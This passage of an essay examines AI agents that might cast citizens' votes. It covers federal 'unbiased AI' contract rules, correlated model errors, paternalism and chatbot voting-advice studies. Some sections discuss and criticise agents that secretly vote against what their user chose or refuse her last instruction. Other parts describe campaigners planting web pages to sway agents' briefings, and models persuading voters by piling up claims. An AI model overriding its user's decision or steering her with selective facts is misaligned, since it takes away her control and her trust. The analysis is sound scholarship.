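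In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a technical summary, guidance for users and a way to report violations. Agencies can also ask for a model's standing instructions and the results of paired-prompt tests. They should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, where practicable. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

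Agencies have since interpreted the principles differently. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) bars a model's responses from promoting or disadvantaging any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The contractor has to confirm every year that the model still complies, and the department can withhold payment if it does not. The Defense Department's recent guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a notice about an output that seems to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

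The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has softened its terms for AI contractors. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*, the March 2026 draft would have forbidden contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments. The final version takes effect on 19 October 2026 and drops that ban, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could mean very different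 things to different people.

The two principles can conflict in a voting agent. If many residents wrongly believe that the revenue goes into the general budget, an agent that tells them about the bus fund is accurate but also helps the charge's supporters. Its statements would pass a fact check, but a count of votes before and after would show a consistent shift to one side. The Energy Department's wording does not settle which test applies. For informed votes, neutrality has to mean correcting mistakes evenly, because requiring corrections to leave the result unchanged would defeat their purpose.

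### Hidden bias in any marker of competence

Philosophers disagreed about who should define political competence long before language models existed. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes. David Estlund objected that educated people may share biases because they are wealthy, white or otherwise privileged, and that these could outweigh the benefit of their education. Adjusting for race and income would not remove this concern, because educated people may also share a biasing trait that nobody has measured.

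Estlund did not claim that such a trait exists. As Ahlstrom-Vij presents his view, a political arrangement is legitimate only if there is no reasonable objection to it. An objection can be reasonable without being correct, and Estlund thought the history of such schemes was enough to make this one reasonable.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens generalise the objection with a medical comparison. Statins lower a person's risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because people take statins when their risk is already high. Similarly, knowledge may improve everyone's voting even if well-informed people vote worse on average than uninformed people, since whatever led them to become informed may also affect their votes in another way.

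That cause could be partisanship rather than race or class. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, so most people have little practical reason to study politics. Partisans have more reason to, because information can confirm their opinions and help them win arguments. A political quiz may then select for partisans, who are both well informed and prone to reading the news selectively. Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has good grounds for expecting knowledgeable voters to choose better, though they don't conclude that such voters choose worse. Unlike Estlund, they endorse their objection outright.

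The objection also applies to a statistical model of informed votes, because the model can't control for every trait that affects both quiz scores and votes, such as ambition or partisanship.

Ingham and Wiens judge voters by whether they pick the best option, whereas an informed vote is supposed to follow the citizen's own values. The problem survives that change of standard. In a simplified, linear version of the regression, the estimated effect of one more right answer is

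*b* + *g* × *δ*

*b* is the true effect of knowledge, *g* is the effect of being a partisan, and *δ* is how much the share of partisans grows with each right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each right answer adds 2 points of support for the congestion charge, being a partisan adds 30 points, and the share of partisans grows by 10 percentage points with each right answer. The model would then estimate that each right answer adds 5 points. Raising someone's score from two to six would add 20 points to her estimated support instead of 8, and the other 12 would come from treating her as more partisan. If being a partisan lowered support by 30 points, the estimate would be −1, so knowledge would appear to reduce support for the charge when it actually increases it.

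### Ahlstrom-Vij's replies and proprietary models

When critics name a variable missing from the model, Ahlstrom-Vij proposes building a better model, but if they say only that something might be missing, he replies that no electoral system could meet a demand for certainty. In ordinary elections, technical faults, low turnout, partisan redistricting and voter suppression can all distort the popular will.

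He suggests averaging the models when reasonable people disagree about which one is right, and averaging his three referendum models gives a shift of 4.7 points towards Remain. He is not very worried about who writes the quiz either, because he expects different mixes of general political questions to give much the same result.

These replies work best when outsiders can inspect the model. Ahlstrom-Vij used survey data that other researchers can obtain, and listed his variables. A critic who suspects partisan zeal can look for a measure of it, rerun the regression and see whether the 4.7 points shrink. (Ingham and Wiens would answer that some of the traits they name are very hard to measure.)

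A critic can't add variables to a proprietary language model. She can send it prompts and study the answers, but the company may replace the model before the election. Her complaint is that the company holds the evidence that would settle whether the model is biased and will not release it, which is more specific than saying that some unknown bias is conceivable. She is asking for an inspection, which is much less than certainty and which ordinary elections provide through observers and recounts. A conservative can make a still more specific objection by citing the published measurements. Telling the critic to build a better model doesn't answer her, because only the company can do that.

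Averaging helps less as well. If each of *n* models has a typical error of *σ*, and the correlation between any two models' errors is *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

*σ* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρ*)

Suppose ten models are each typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 3 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically wrong by 8 points, and adding a thousand more models would barely help. Companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, and most of the models lean the same way in tests, so their errors are probably far from independent. Somebody would also have to decide which models were reasonable enough to include.

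Estlund's test applies to political arrangements. Marta's private choice of an agent may not have to pass it, any more than her choice of newspaper does. An agent that the city assigned to every resident would have to pass, and a proprietary agent assigned this way would probably fail. The hardest case is an agent that half the electorate has privately chosen, because its maker could decide elections although nobody gave the maker that role.

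### One error in a million votes

Unrelated mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose a million residents would split 51% to 49% for the congestion charge if they were informed, and each resident's agent has an independent 10% chance of casting the wrong vote. The charge would still get about 50.8% of the vote, and chance would almost never reverse the result.

Now suppose that all the agents use the same model, and its only error is to confuse the ordinance with an earlier draft that had no bus fund. If that error makes the agents of one in twenty supporters vote against the charge, the charge gets about 48.5% of the vote. It loses when it should have passed, even though each agent is now right 97% of the time instead of 90%.

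Human voters also share mistakes, often picked up from the same newspaper or politician. But journalists and opponents can hear a politician's false claim and reply to it, while the model's error would appear only in a million private explanations. The company could make the error visible by publishing how many votes each claim had changed. If one claim about the revenue clause had changed 25,000 votes, both campaigns would check it.

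### Campaigning for the model's vote

In a modelled democracy, parties would court the preferences that the model predicts, so Ahlstrom-Vij expects movements based on ignorance to get less attention. Parties would have to anticipate the model's predictions, and any that did so badly would spend the time after each election catching up.

A party can influence a regression mainly by informing people or by lobbying over the quiz. Campaigners would have many more ways to influence an agent that searches the web. Opponents of the charge could publish fifty web pages about a supposed loophole that lets the council divert the bus money. Hardly any residents would read them, so hardly anyone would rebut them. But if the claim got into the briefing of a widely used agent, it could win tens of thousands of votes. The pages may not need a good argument, since Wali and Tayyab found that articles about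 pasta and chess could shift models' answers. How well this would work depends on how the agent selects and checks its sources. An agent that read only the ordinance would be much harder to mislead about the revenue, but the ordinance contains no traffic forecast.

A governing party can influence models more directly, because it can set the terms on which the government buys them. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* notes that Claude's answers can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and argues that Anthropic is adjusting the model to current political demands. Anthropic says it aims to treat opposing views equally. Whichever account is right, model makers would have an incentive to meet such demands under any government. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in FedScoop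 that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the softened federal clause broadly. If the same models also cast citizens' votes, a government that pressed their makers to change them would be influencing the next election.

### Ways to share the control

Publishing the definition of "informed" would at least let people argue about it. OpenAI ties its bias test to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which commits the company to objectivity by default with the user in control. A voting agent would need a much more concrete document that states which sources count, what stays fixed about the citizen and how the agent weighs experts who disagree. Vought's memo already lets agencies ask for a model's instructions on handling incomplete or contradictory information. But a specification describes only what the company intends, so outsiders would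 also have to test the exact version that will vote. The company would then have to leave that version unchanged until the polls close. The General Services Administration's clause gives contractors seven days to report a change that makes a model more biased, which is too slow if the change comes on the eve of a referendum.

Competition limits how much damage one company can do. If only a tenth of residents had used the model with the outdated draft, the charge would still have won with about 50.7%. Competition helps less against a leaning that most models share, or a false claim that they all draw from the same website. Companies would also compete to seem neutral, and an agent that never mentions the bus fund may seem the most neutral to Marta.

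Citizens could instead choose their own sources. This spreads the errors out and forces campaigners to win over many sources. But if Marta picks the drivers' newsletter where she got the idea about the general budget, her informed vote will be the same as her mirrored one. A better arrangement would give every agent the text of the ordinance and let Marta choose whose traffic forecasts to trust. The campaigns would then argue about which claims belong in the part every agent receives.

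A citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that studies a question and makes recommendations, could draw that line with less of a stake in the result than a company, a council or a party. Ingham and Wiens give some support for choosing people at random. They find that a lottery in which randomly selected citizens receive training and then vote avoids selection bias if the sample is large, everyone selected takes part and no exam excludes anyone afterwards. The members would then differ from the public only in what they had learned. However, Ingham and Wiens warn that organisers' biases can get into the briefing materials, so the campaigns on both sides would need to check what the assembly reads.

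An assembly could not review every fact on a ballot with hundreds of items. But it could set general rules once, such as how many independent sources a claim needs and what an agent does when forecasts conflict, and then hear appeals about the few facts that change the most votes. Companies would still apply the rules, so the assembly would need outside testers to check that the companies followed them. A resident who lost the referendum might still reject the rules, but she would have had the same chance as anyone else of helping to write them.

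## The charge of paternalism

Even if a citizens' assembly wrote fair rules about facts, Marta could still object to how her agent used them. She opposed the congestion charge, and her agent voted for it. She may well call that paternalism, as people do with seat-belt laws and doctors who hide a diagnosis. Showing her that the agent got the facts right doesn't answer her complaint, because it is about who decides.

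### Interference and insult

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin defines one person as treating another paternalistically if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes that doing so will improve her welfare or in some way promote her interests, values or good. The second condition is met even if she is unaware of the interference and so has neither consented nor refused. A designer can't escape the definition by pointing out that an informed vote follows Marta's concern for her neighbours, because acting to promote her values satisfies the third condition.

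Other philosophers think the wrong lies in the judgment behind the interference. Jonathan Quong holds that the paternalist assumes someone cannot effectively pursue her own good, and so fails to treat her as a free and equal citizen. For Seana Shiffrin, the paternalist substitutes his judgment for another person's on a matter that is hers to decide, because he considers his own better. On this view he need not be acting for her good, which makes a large difference for voting.

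Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong, because it implies that the other person can't make good judgments for herself. He denies that coercion explains the wrong, since a more coercive act can be less objectionable than a less coercive one. In an example from Peter de Marneffe, a government offers gay people free psychotherapy to change their orientation, hoping to make them happier. The offer removes no one's choices, yet it is clearly paternalistic.

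The insult account needs some care because, as de Marneffe points out, being wrong about one decision doesn't make a person stupid. If Marta's agent tells her that she is wrong about the revenue, it implies only that she, like almost everyone, hasn't read one clause of an ordinance. It would imply much more if it assumed that she didn't know what she cared about. How the agent acts on its correction also matters, because telling her invites a reply, while voting without telling her implies that her reply wouldn't be worth hearing.

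### Correcting means and replacing ends

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weak paternalist as someone who interferes only with means likely to defeat a person's own ends. A weak paternalist would stop a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float to the ground. Only a strong paternalist would stop a man who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, since stopping him would overrule his values.

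When Marta's agent corrects her belief about the bus fund, it corrects her choice of means, because she wants better buses and her no vote works against them. An agent that cast the reflective or interest-based vote without her agreement would be strongly paternalistic, because it would change how much weight she gives to care workers or leave her neighbours out of the calculation.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend interference with means. They recommend "nudges", such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, which forbid nothing but make people more likely to choose well. They say a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In a passage that Cornell quotes, they still call this paternalism, because planners are "not trying to track people's anticipated choices" but to move people towards their own welfare. A mirroring agent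 does track people's choices, so it isn't paternalistic even in their very broad sense. An informed vote is harder to classify, because it tracks a choice that Marta would make only after learning something.

Their standard also leaves open which of Marta's judgments counts. Today she judges the charge bad, but after reading the ordinance she would judge it good. Sunstein and Thaler look to what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and full self-control. The economist Robert Sugden objects that this makes the judge an imaginary person. The approach assumes that everyone contains a rational chooser whose stable preferences are hidden by psychological errors. But a diner who takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first, may not be making a reasoning error. Perhaps his desires respond to the display, in which case removing his errors reveals no preference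 between the two. The planner then has to supply one, so the result is better in the planner's judgment rather than the diner's.

Sugden's objection is serious for an interest-based vote, and for any vote that flips when the agent quotes the charge per year instead of per day. It has less force against the correction about the bus fund, because the real Marta can say in advance how she would vote if the money went to buses. Sunstein counts satellite navigation as a nudge, and an agent that points out the bus fund does something similar for a voter who knows what outcome she wants. But satellite navigation doesn't drive the car, so an agent that also casts the vote needs further justification.

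### Four ways to cast the same vote

Suppose that four different agents all correct the mistake about the bus fund, leave Marta's values alone and would cast the same yes.

| Agent | Paternalistic on Dworkin's definition? | Insulting? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes secretly | Yes, if it does so for Marta's sake | Yes |
| Tells her and votes yes unless she objects | Mildly, because silence isn't consent | Somewhat |
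| Follows a setting she chose and can revoke | No | No |
| Corrects everyone's vote by law | Yes, if the law is for the voters' own sake | Probably |

The agent that keeps its votes secret tells Marta only that it has voted, and she assumes that it voted no. She can't dispute its reason or notice if it used an outdated draft of the ordinance. The company that made it might say that she would approve if she knew, but then the company has little reason not to tell her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, once she became aware of it, she would reject it and it would stop working. The company can't find out whether its agent passes this test while it keeps the agent's votes secret. If the company changes her vote because it likes congestion charges, it isn't trying to help her, so Dworkin's definition of paternalism no longer applies and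 "fraud" would be a better word.

The disclosed agent comes with the city's voting app. A week before the referendum, it sends Marta a message saying that it will vote yes because the revenue pays for buses, and that she can reply to change this. Fulay and colleagues think that any trustee-like behaviour should be explicit like this. The message removes the deception and lets her answer, but she never asked for a correction and may not have opened it. Disclosure may not make people reconsider, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default option influenced people just as much when they knew that someone had chosen it for its effectiveness. They may have been happy with the option or not have thought about it. If the message arrives after the polls close, Marta has no more control than she has with the secret agent.

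Residents' approval of such an agent would be hard to interpret. In a series of experiments, Fox and Tannenbaum found that people on the left accepted nudges when the example was a liberal policy and objected when it was a conservative one, while people on the right did the opposite. A fair survey would have to describe agents that correct mistakes in both political directions.

When Marta chooses the setting herself, she is using her own judgment about how to vote, and the agent does her a service, as a friend would by checking a form before she signs it. Her consent covers only what she understood, so it wouldn't cover a software update that began to revise her values. If she writes on the eve of the vote, "Forget the buses, vote no," and the agent refuses because her request is uninformed, the agent becomes paternalistic, even though she chose the setting freely. Her case differs from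 that of some psychiatric patients, who sign advance instructions asking doctors to ignore what they say in a later crisis. Marta isn't ill; she has changed her mind, possibly for a good reason that her agent hasn't heard.

A law that corrected everybody's vote would lack Marta's consent even if a large majority had passed it. Dworkin mentions a contractualist defence, that interference is justified if we would all agree to it given suitable knowledge and motives. People might accept compulsory seat belts because they know they give too little weight to the future. They might also accept corrected votes because they know they don't read ordinances. But they could just as reasonably prefer a leaflet with the ballot paper, which would correct many of the same mistakes and leave the vote to them.

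A law that applies to everyone is less insulting to Marta than one that singles her out. But the changes to people's votes could still fall mostly on certain groups, as they did on Republican and low-income profiles when Fulay and colleagues used trustee prompts. People whose votes officials regularly rewrote would have reason to feel insulted, whatever the law's stated purpose.

### The reply that voting affects others

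Ahlstrom-Vij argues that acting on voters' informed preferences isn't paternalistic, because votes shape the rules that everyone lives under. Someone who replaces an ignorant vote need not be trying to make the voter better off. The classic cases of paternalism concern helmets, seat belts and recreational drugs, where a choice mainly affects the person who makes it. He would not model people's informed preferences about whom to marry or which career to pursue, because those choices are also mainly personal. He adds that interference requires less evidence when the conduct affects others.

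This is a good reply to Dworkin's definition if the motive is to protect other people. But his argument from regret, that voters who act in ignorance let themselves down, gives a reason that concerns the voter. He acknowledges that paternalism can have mixed motives, and the word "only" in Dworkin's definition would exclude such cases. Still, it would be odd if adding a concern for others removed Marta's objection to the part done in her name.

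The reply is weaker against Shiffrin. On her account, paternalism need not aim at anyone's good, so all that matters is whether the vote is Marta's to decide. Ahlstrom-Vij could say that it isn't entirely hers, because it gives her power over others. John Stuart Mill took that view, calling the vote a trust and arguing that citizens should usually cast it in public. But a trust in Mill's sense still leaves the decision to the person who holds it. Marta's neighbours may criticise her for voting carelessly, but that doesn't give them a right to vote for her.

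A private agent can hardly justify correcting Marta's vote by its effect on others. If she has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the referendum, correcting her vote alone does almost nothing for her neighbours. The argument is strong only when very many votes change together, so if it supports anything, it supports a law.

Appealing to other people's welfare also doesn't favour the informed vote in particular. In the invented survey on the congestion charge, drivers who knew more supported it less, because they found out what it would cost them. If the agent voted as a selfish driver would with better information, it could change a yes that helped his neighbours into a no. If the neighbours' welfare justifies correcting his factual mistakes, it seems to justify overruling his selfishness too, and then the agent should vote by its own judgment of the common good.

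### What the reply concedes

Ahlstrom-Vij rejects the word "paternalism", and so accepts that a citizen may be overridden for the sake of other people, not for the citizen's own good. Brennan accepts this openly. His competence principle gives citizens a right not to be subject to high-stakes decisions made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. He would restrict the vote to those who can demonstrate competence, whereas Ahlstrom-Vij lets everyone take part.

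An egalitarian can object that taking part is not enough. Ahlstrom-Vij himself quotes Thomas Christiano's view that democracy gives people effective rights to "participate as equals in a crucial stage of the decision-making". Modelled democracy replaces everyone's stated choice with a prediction, even if they are well informed, so a Leave voter who answered every quiz question correctly would still count as partly in favour of Remain. This treats people equally in one sense, because nobody's own vote is counted. A compulsory personal agent that corrected only mistakes would lack even that equality, because it would change only some people's votes.

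Ahlstrom-Vij answers that voting is only a means. Rule by the people is good because it makes government more likely to follow their preferences, so they lose nothing of value if modelling does this better. Lazar and Manuali disagree. They think the equal right to control political power matters partly because actual influence can never be equal. Some people hold office and others don't, but equal votes affirm that everyone has the same standing. On this view, Marta loses something when the state replaces her vote, even if the new vote leads to a better policy.

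Existing law is mostly consistent with Lazar and Manuali's view. States take driving licences away from people who can't drive safely. Modern democracies don't take votes away from people who haven't read the ordinance, even though ignorant voting can also harm others. The equality objection doesn't apply to an agent that Marta has chosen and can revoke, because she is deciding how to use her own equal share.

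### Patients who cannot decide

Medicine has the most experience with making choices for people according to their own values. If a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, American doctors and relatives are supposed to follow any instructions she left. If there are none, they try to choose as she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If they know too little about her to do that, they choose what is best for her, a standard called best interests.

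Substituted judgment resembles an informed vote more than a vote that copies current preferences. A patient may never have heard of the illness she now has, so her daughter has no opinion to repeat. The daughter then has to combine what the doctors tell her with what she knows of her mother's values.

Relatives are not especially good at predicting which treatments a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and a relative or other representative tried to predict their answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when patients had picked their own representative or had discussed their wishes beforehand.

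Annette Rid and David Wendler have proposed a "patient preference predictor", a statistical model that would estimate an incapacitated patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and records of her earlier decisions. Supporters hope that such software will predict patients' wishes more accurately than relatives do, spare relatives some of the distress of deciding, and help patients who have no family. Critics object that a model can predict a patient's choice from her age and religion without using any of her reasons, and that families may feel obliged to defer to it. Rid and Wendler see their predictor as an aid to the family's decision rather than a replacement for it. Training on the patient's own words takes in some of her reasons, but a program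 that writes in her voice could also make its guesses about her wishes seem much more certain than they are.

Substituted judgment is a poor precedent for voting agents, because doctors rely on it only when the patient can't answer. If she can, they have to explain her condition, ask her and accept her refusal, even if she will die without the treatment. A doctor who skipped the question because software was 90% certain of the answer would wrong her even if the software turned out to be right. Marta is conscious and competent, and her agent can reach her by phone. The medical rule that fits her case is informed consent, so her agent should tell her about the bus fund and then ask how she wants to vote.

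Even someone who dislikes paternalism might allow a short delay. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who accept only "soft" paternalism would hold him back until they knew whether he was aware of the danger, then let him cross if he still wanted to. By the same reasoning, an agent could hold Marta's no vote until she has seen one sentence about the revenue, as long as it then casts whichever vote she chooses.

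Sometimes the agent can't ask Marta, because she is unreachable or the ballot has hundreds of questions. Predicting her vote is then justified by some of the same reasons as predicting a patient's choice in a hospital, but it is less urgent, because the agent can leave a question blank while doctors must either treat a patient or not. Falling back on best interests is also much less suitable for voting. Treatment mainly affects the patient, but a referendum affects the whole city, and Marta may not want to vote for her own benefit.

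### What citizens would stop learning

Lazar and Manuali also value democracy because it lets people exercise civic virtue by taking part in political life. A tradition that goes back to Aristotle holds that this is part of a good life, whatever policies result. They argue that nobody can develop civic virtue by delegating politics to an AI agent. They also worry about society as a whole, because people who take part in public life sometimes come up with political ideas that no model could have derived from existing preferences.

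An agent that casts informed votes may do more damage here than one that mirrors current preferences. If Marta's agent repeats her mistakes, she has a reason to look for them. If it corrects them silently, she can remain wrong about the bus fund for years without any apparent consequence. But if it tells her where the money goes, she might learn more than she would have without an agent. Lazar and Manuali themselves favour using language models to help citizens find, translate and simplify political information, as long as the models play no part in the formal decision.

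Forbidding Marta to delegate on the grounds that politics is good for her character would also be a strange way to protect her from paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls interference for someone's moral improvement "moral paternalism". A critic of voting agents can avoid this charge by appealing instead to other people's interest in having active fellow citizens. That interest is a good reason to encourage participation, but a weaker one for banning an agent that somebody wants.

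An agent could also remove what little incentive voters have to inform themselves. Suppose that reading the ordinance has a 30% chance of changing Marta's vote, that her vote has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the referendum, and that the right result is worth $1,000 to her. The expected benefit of reading is

0.3 × 0.00001 × $1,000 = $0.003

or about a third of a cent. If the agent would correct her vote anyway, the benefit is zero. Ahlstrom-Vij therefore has a point when he replies that modelled democracy can't destroy an incentive that barely exists. He also suggests a new one. Once people understand that their informed preferences are their real ones, they have a reason to become informed, so that they can think and act by what they truly want. His interviewers would tell voters how much they know, which might prompt some to learn more.

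His new incentive seems weak, because a voter whose real preferences already count has less need to discover them. Most people who follow politics presumably do so because they are interested, enjoy arguing or feel responsible for how they vote, not to gain a third of a cent. That sense of responsibility could fade if their own vote no longer counted. The model's estimates would then eventually get worse too, because they would be based on fewer and less typical informed citizens.

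### Repeating a mistake the agent knows about

A mirroring agent is open to the opposite complaint. Suppose it has the ordinance on file, knows that Marta opposes the charge only because she thinks the money goes into the general budget, and casts her no vote without telling her she is mistaken. When she finds out, she could fairly say that it had failed her. She would say the same of an accountant who noticed an error in her tax return but filed it anyway because she had made the error herself. Ahlstrom-Vij's argument from regret works here, because she wanted better buses and her agent knowingly helped her vote against them.

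Silence can even be paternalistic. Dworkin counts withholding information that someone has a right to have among the clear cases of interfering with her autonomy. If the agent said nothing because the company had programmed it not to upset users with corrections, the company would be treating Marta like a patient whose doctor hides the diagnosis to spare her feelings.

The complaint shows that the agent owed her the information, not that it should have voted yes. Similarly, the accountant should call before filing but shouldn't enter a figure the client has expressly rejected. If Marta reads about the bus fund and still says no, her agent can vote no without failing her, because she is no longer making the mistake it had identified.

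If Marta's agent can't reach her before the polls close, she may have grounds for complaint whichever way it votes. Voting no would repeat an error the agent could have corrected, while voting yes would contradict the last thing she told it. Fulay and colleagues describe a similar choice between letting someone decide badly and eroding her autonomy. The agent's confidence that Marta is mistaken isn't enough to justify voting yes, because she might mind an unauthorised yes much more than an uninformed no. Only she can say which she would mind less, and the agent can ask her when she first installs it.

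## Designs that combine the two instructions

A designer can have the agent follow Marta's current preferences on some questions and its estimate of her informed vote on others. Alternatively, the agent can use that estimate only to decide when to contact her.

| Design | Inputs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, then mirror | A briefing and Marta's answer | Cast whatever she says after reading the briefing |
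| Ask when it matters | Estimates of her mirrored and informed votes, and how much she cares about the subject | Ask her when the doubt and the stakes are high enough, and otherwise vote |
| Her aims, experts' facts | Her priorities and experts' forecasts | Vote for whichever option the forecasts favour, judged by her priorities |
| Split by expert agreement | Her current views and a list of matters on which experts agree | Cast informed votes on those matters and mirrored votes on the rest |
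| Chosen mode | Her settings for each subject | Follow the settings until she changes them |

### Brief her, then mirror her answer

In the simplest design, the agent sends Marta the clause about the bus fund, asks how she wants to vote and casts her answer. It doesn't have to predict how she would react to the clause, which language models do poorly. There is also little reason to call the design paternalistic, because she decides with the facts in front of her. But reading the briefings would take her ten hours if a ballot has 300 questions and each briefing takes two minutes.

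In *How to vote well* (Cardiff University, 2019), Ahlstrom-Vij argues that voters owe it to others and to themselves to vote as they would if fully informed, but that learning enough takes a long time and may not work. As a quicker kind of briefing, he put a regression model online that estimates how British voters would vote if informed, and he advises them to take its estimate into account. Voters still make the decision themselves, unlike in his later proposal for modelled democracy.

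A reader's comment under the post warns that if many people follow such advice, whoever builds the model could practice "conceptual gerrymandering" by trying thousands of ways of grouping voters and publishing the one that produces the result they want. The reader suggests that uninformed voters should follow a lottery weighted by the model's estimates instead of picking the most likely option. That would keep each group from voting unanimously, so a dishonest designer would gain little by shifting a group's estimate from 49% to 51%. But a voter who lets a lottery decide is no longer taking advice in any ordinary sense.

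### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some people already have a chatbot brief them before they vote. Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* that before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5% of voters had used one to decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to it. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports on a university consortium's survey of 1,220 people in the Netherlands before the parliamentary election of October 2025. In that survey, 10% said they were likely to ask a chatbot for election advice, with the share ranging from 17% of those under 35 to 6% of those 55 or older. The Dutch figures measure intentions, so actual use may have been lower.

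Few Americans seem to want chatbots' advice on how to vote. In Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), 8% of adults said they were using chatbots to learn about that year's elections. Of those, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

Chatbots have not given good voting advice. *AP warns* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established questionnaire websites. The chatbots ranked the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, notes that they often did this whether or not those parties matched the user's stated preferences. Some parties hardly ever appeared,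 even when the user's positions matched theirs perfectly.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* reports more favourable findings, but the Dutch authority used a stricter standard. A recommendation can be better than many voters' own choices and still be much worse than one from a purpose-built questionnaire.

The authority repeated the test before the 2026 municipal elections with ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok. NL Times' *Dutch regulator warns AI chatbots ignore local parties ahead of municipal elections* reports that the chatbots systematically overlooked local parties. Erikson attributes this to a relative lack of information about those parties. Marta's referendum is also local, so her agent needs the text of the ordinance, because its model's training data may contain little about the referendum.

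Chatbots get even simple facts wrong. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a democracy research nonprofit's continuing test of seven chatbots. In October 2026, 5.1% of their answers contained a clear factual error, and 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. On questions about voting, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT one time in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through a developers' interface, where some safeguards may not have been active, but the researchers said they had compared it with the ordinary website and found similar results. At an error rate of 5%, about 15 of 300 briefings would contain a clear mistake.

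It is harder to establish whether people learn from such advice. Participants in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tried a chatbot version of a voting-advice website and mostly agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. The rating measures how much they felt they had learned, and people who used chatbots every day were more than twice as likely to report a higher gain as people who rarely or never did. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, said that a chatbot may pick out whatever supports the way a voter already leans, leaving her "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

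Governments disagree about how to handle voting advice from chatbots. Brazil's electoral court banned it in March 2026, and van der Burgt of the Dutch authority told Euronews (2025) that chatbots should refuse to give it, as they refuse to help people make improvised weapons. Erikson would rather have independent auditors check the advice, because the older questionnaires mostly attract educated people who already follow politics. A refusal rule might still let an agent send Marta the clause about the bus fund, as long as it didn't recommend a vote. But the distinction between informing and recommending is hard to maintain, because a well-chosen fact can work as a recommendation.

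### When informing becomes steering

An agent that briefs Marta has often already estimated how she would vote if informed. It could then select only true facts and still lead her to that vote.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive language models and people are. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or a model that argued for it, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and the models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported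 it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

The researchers had instructed the models to persuade by providing information, so the conversations would have looked much like briefings to participants. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, which is a good reason to distrust users' own reports of how much they learned from a voting-advice chatbot.

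Shorter messages make the models less persuasive, but still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. When the researchers held the models to the length and pace of human replies, the number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The models' advantage was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, and these are the people an agent has most reason to brief.

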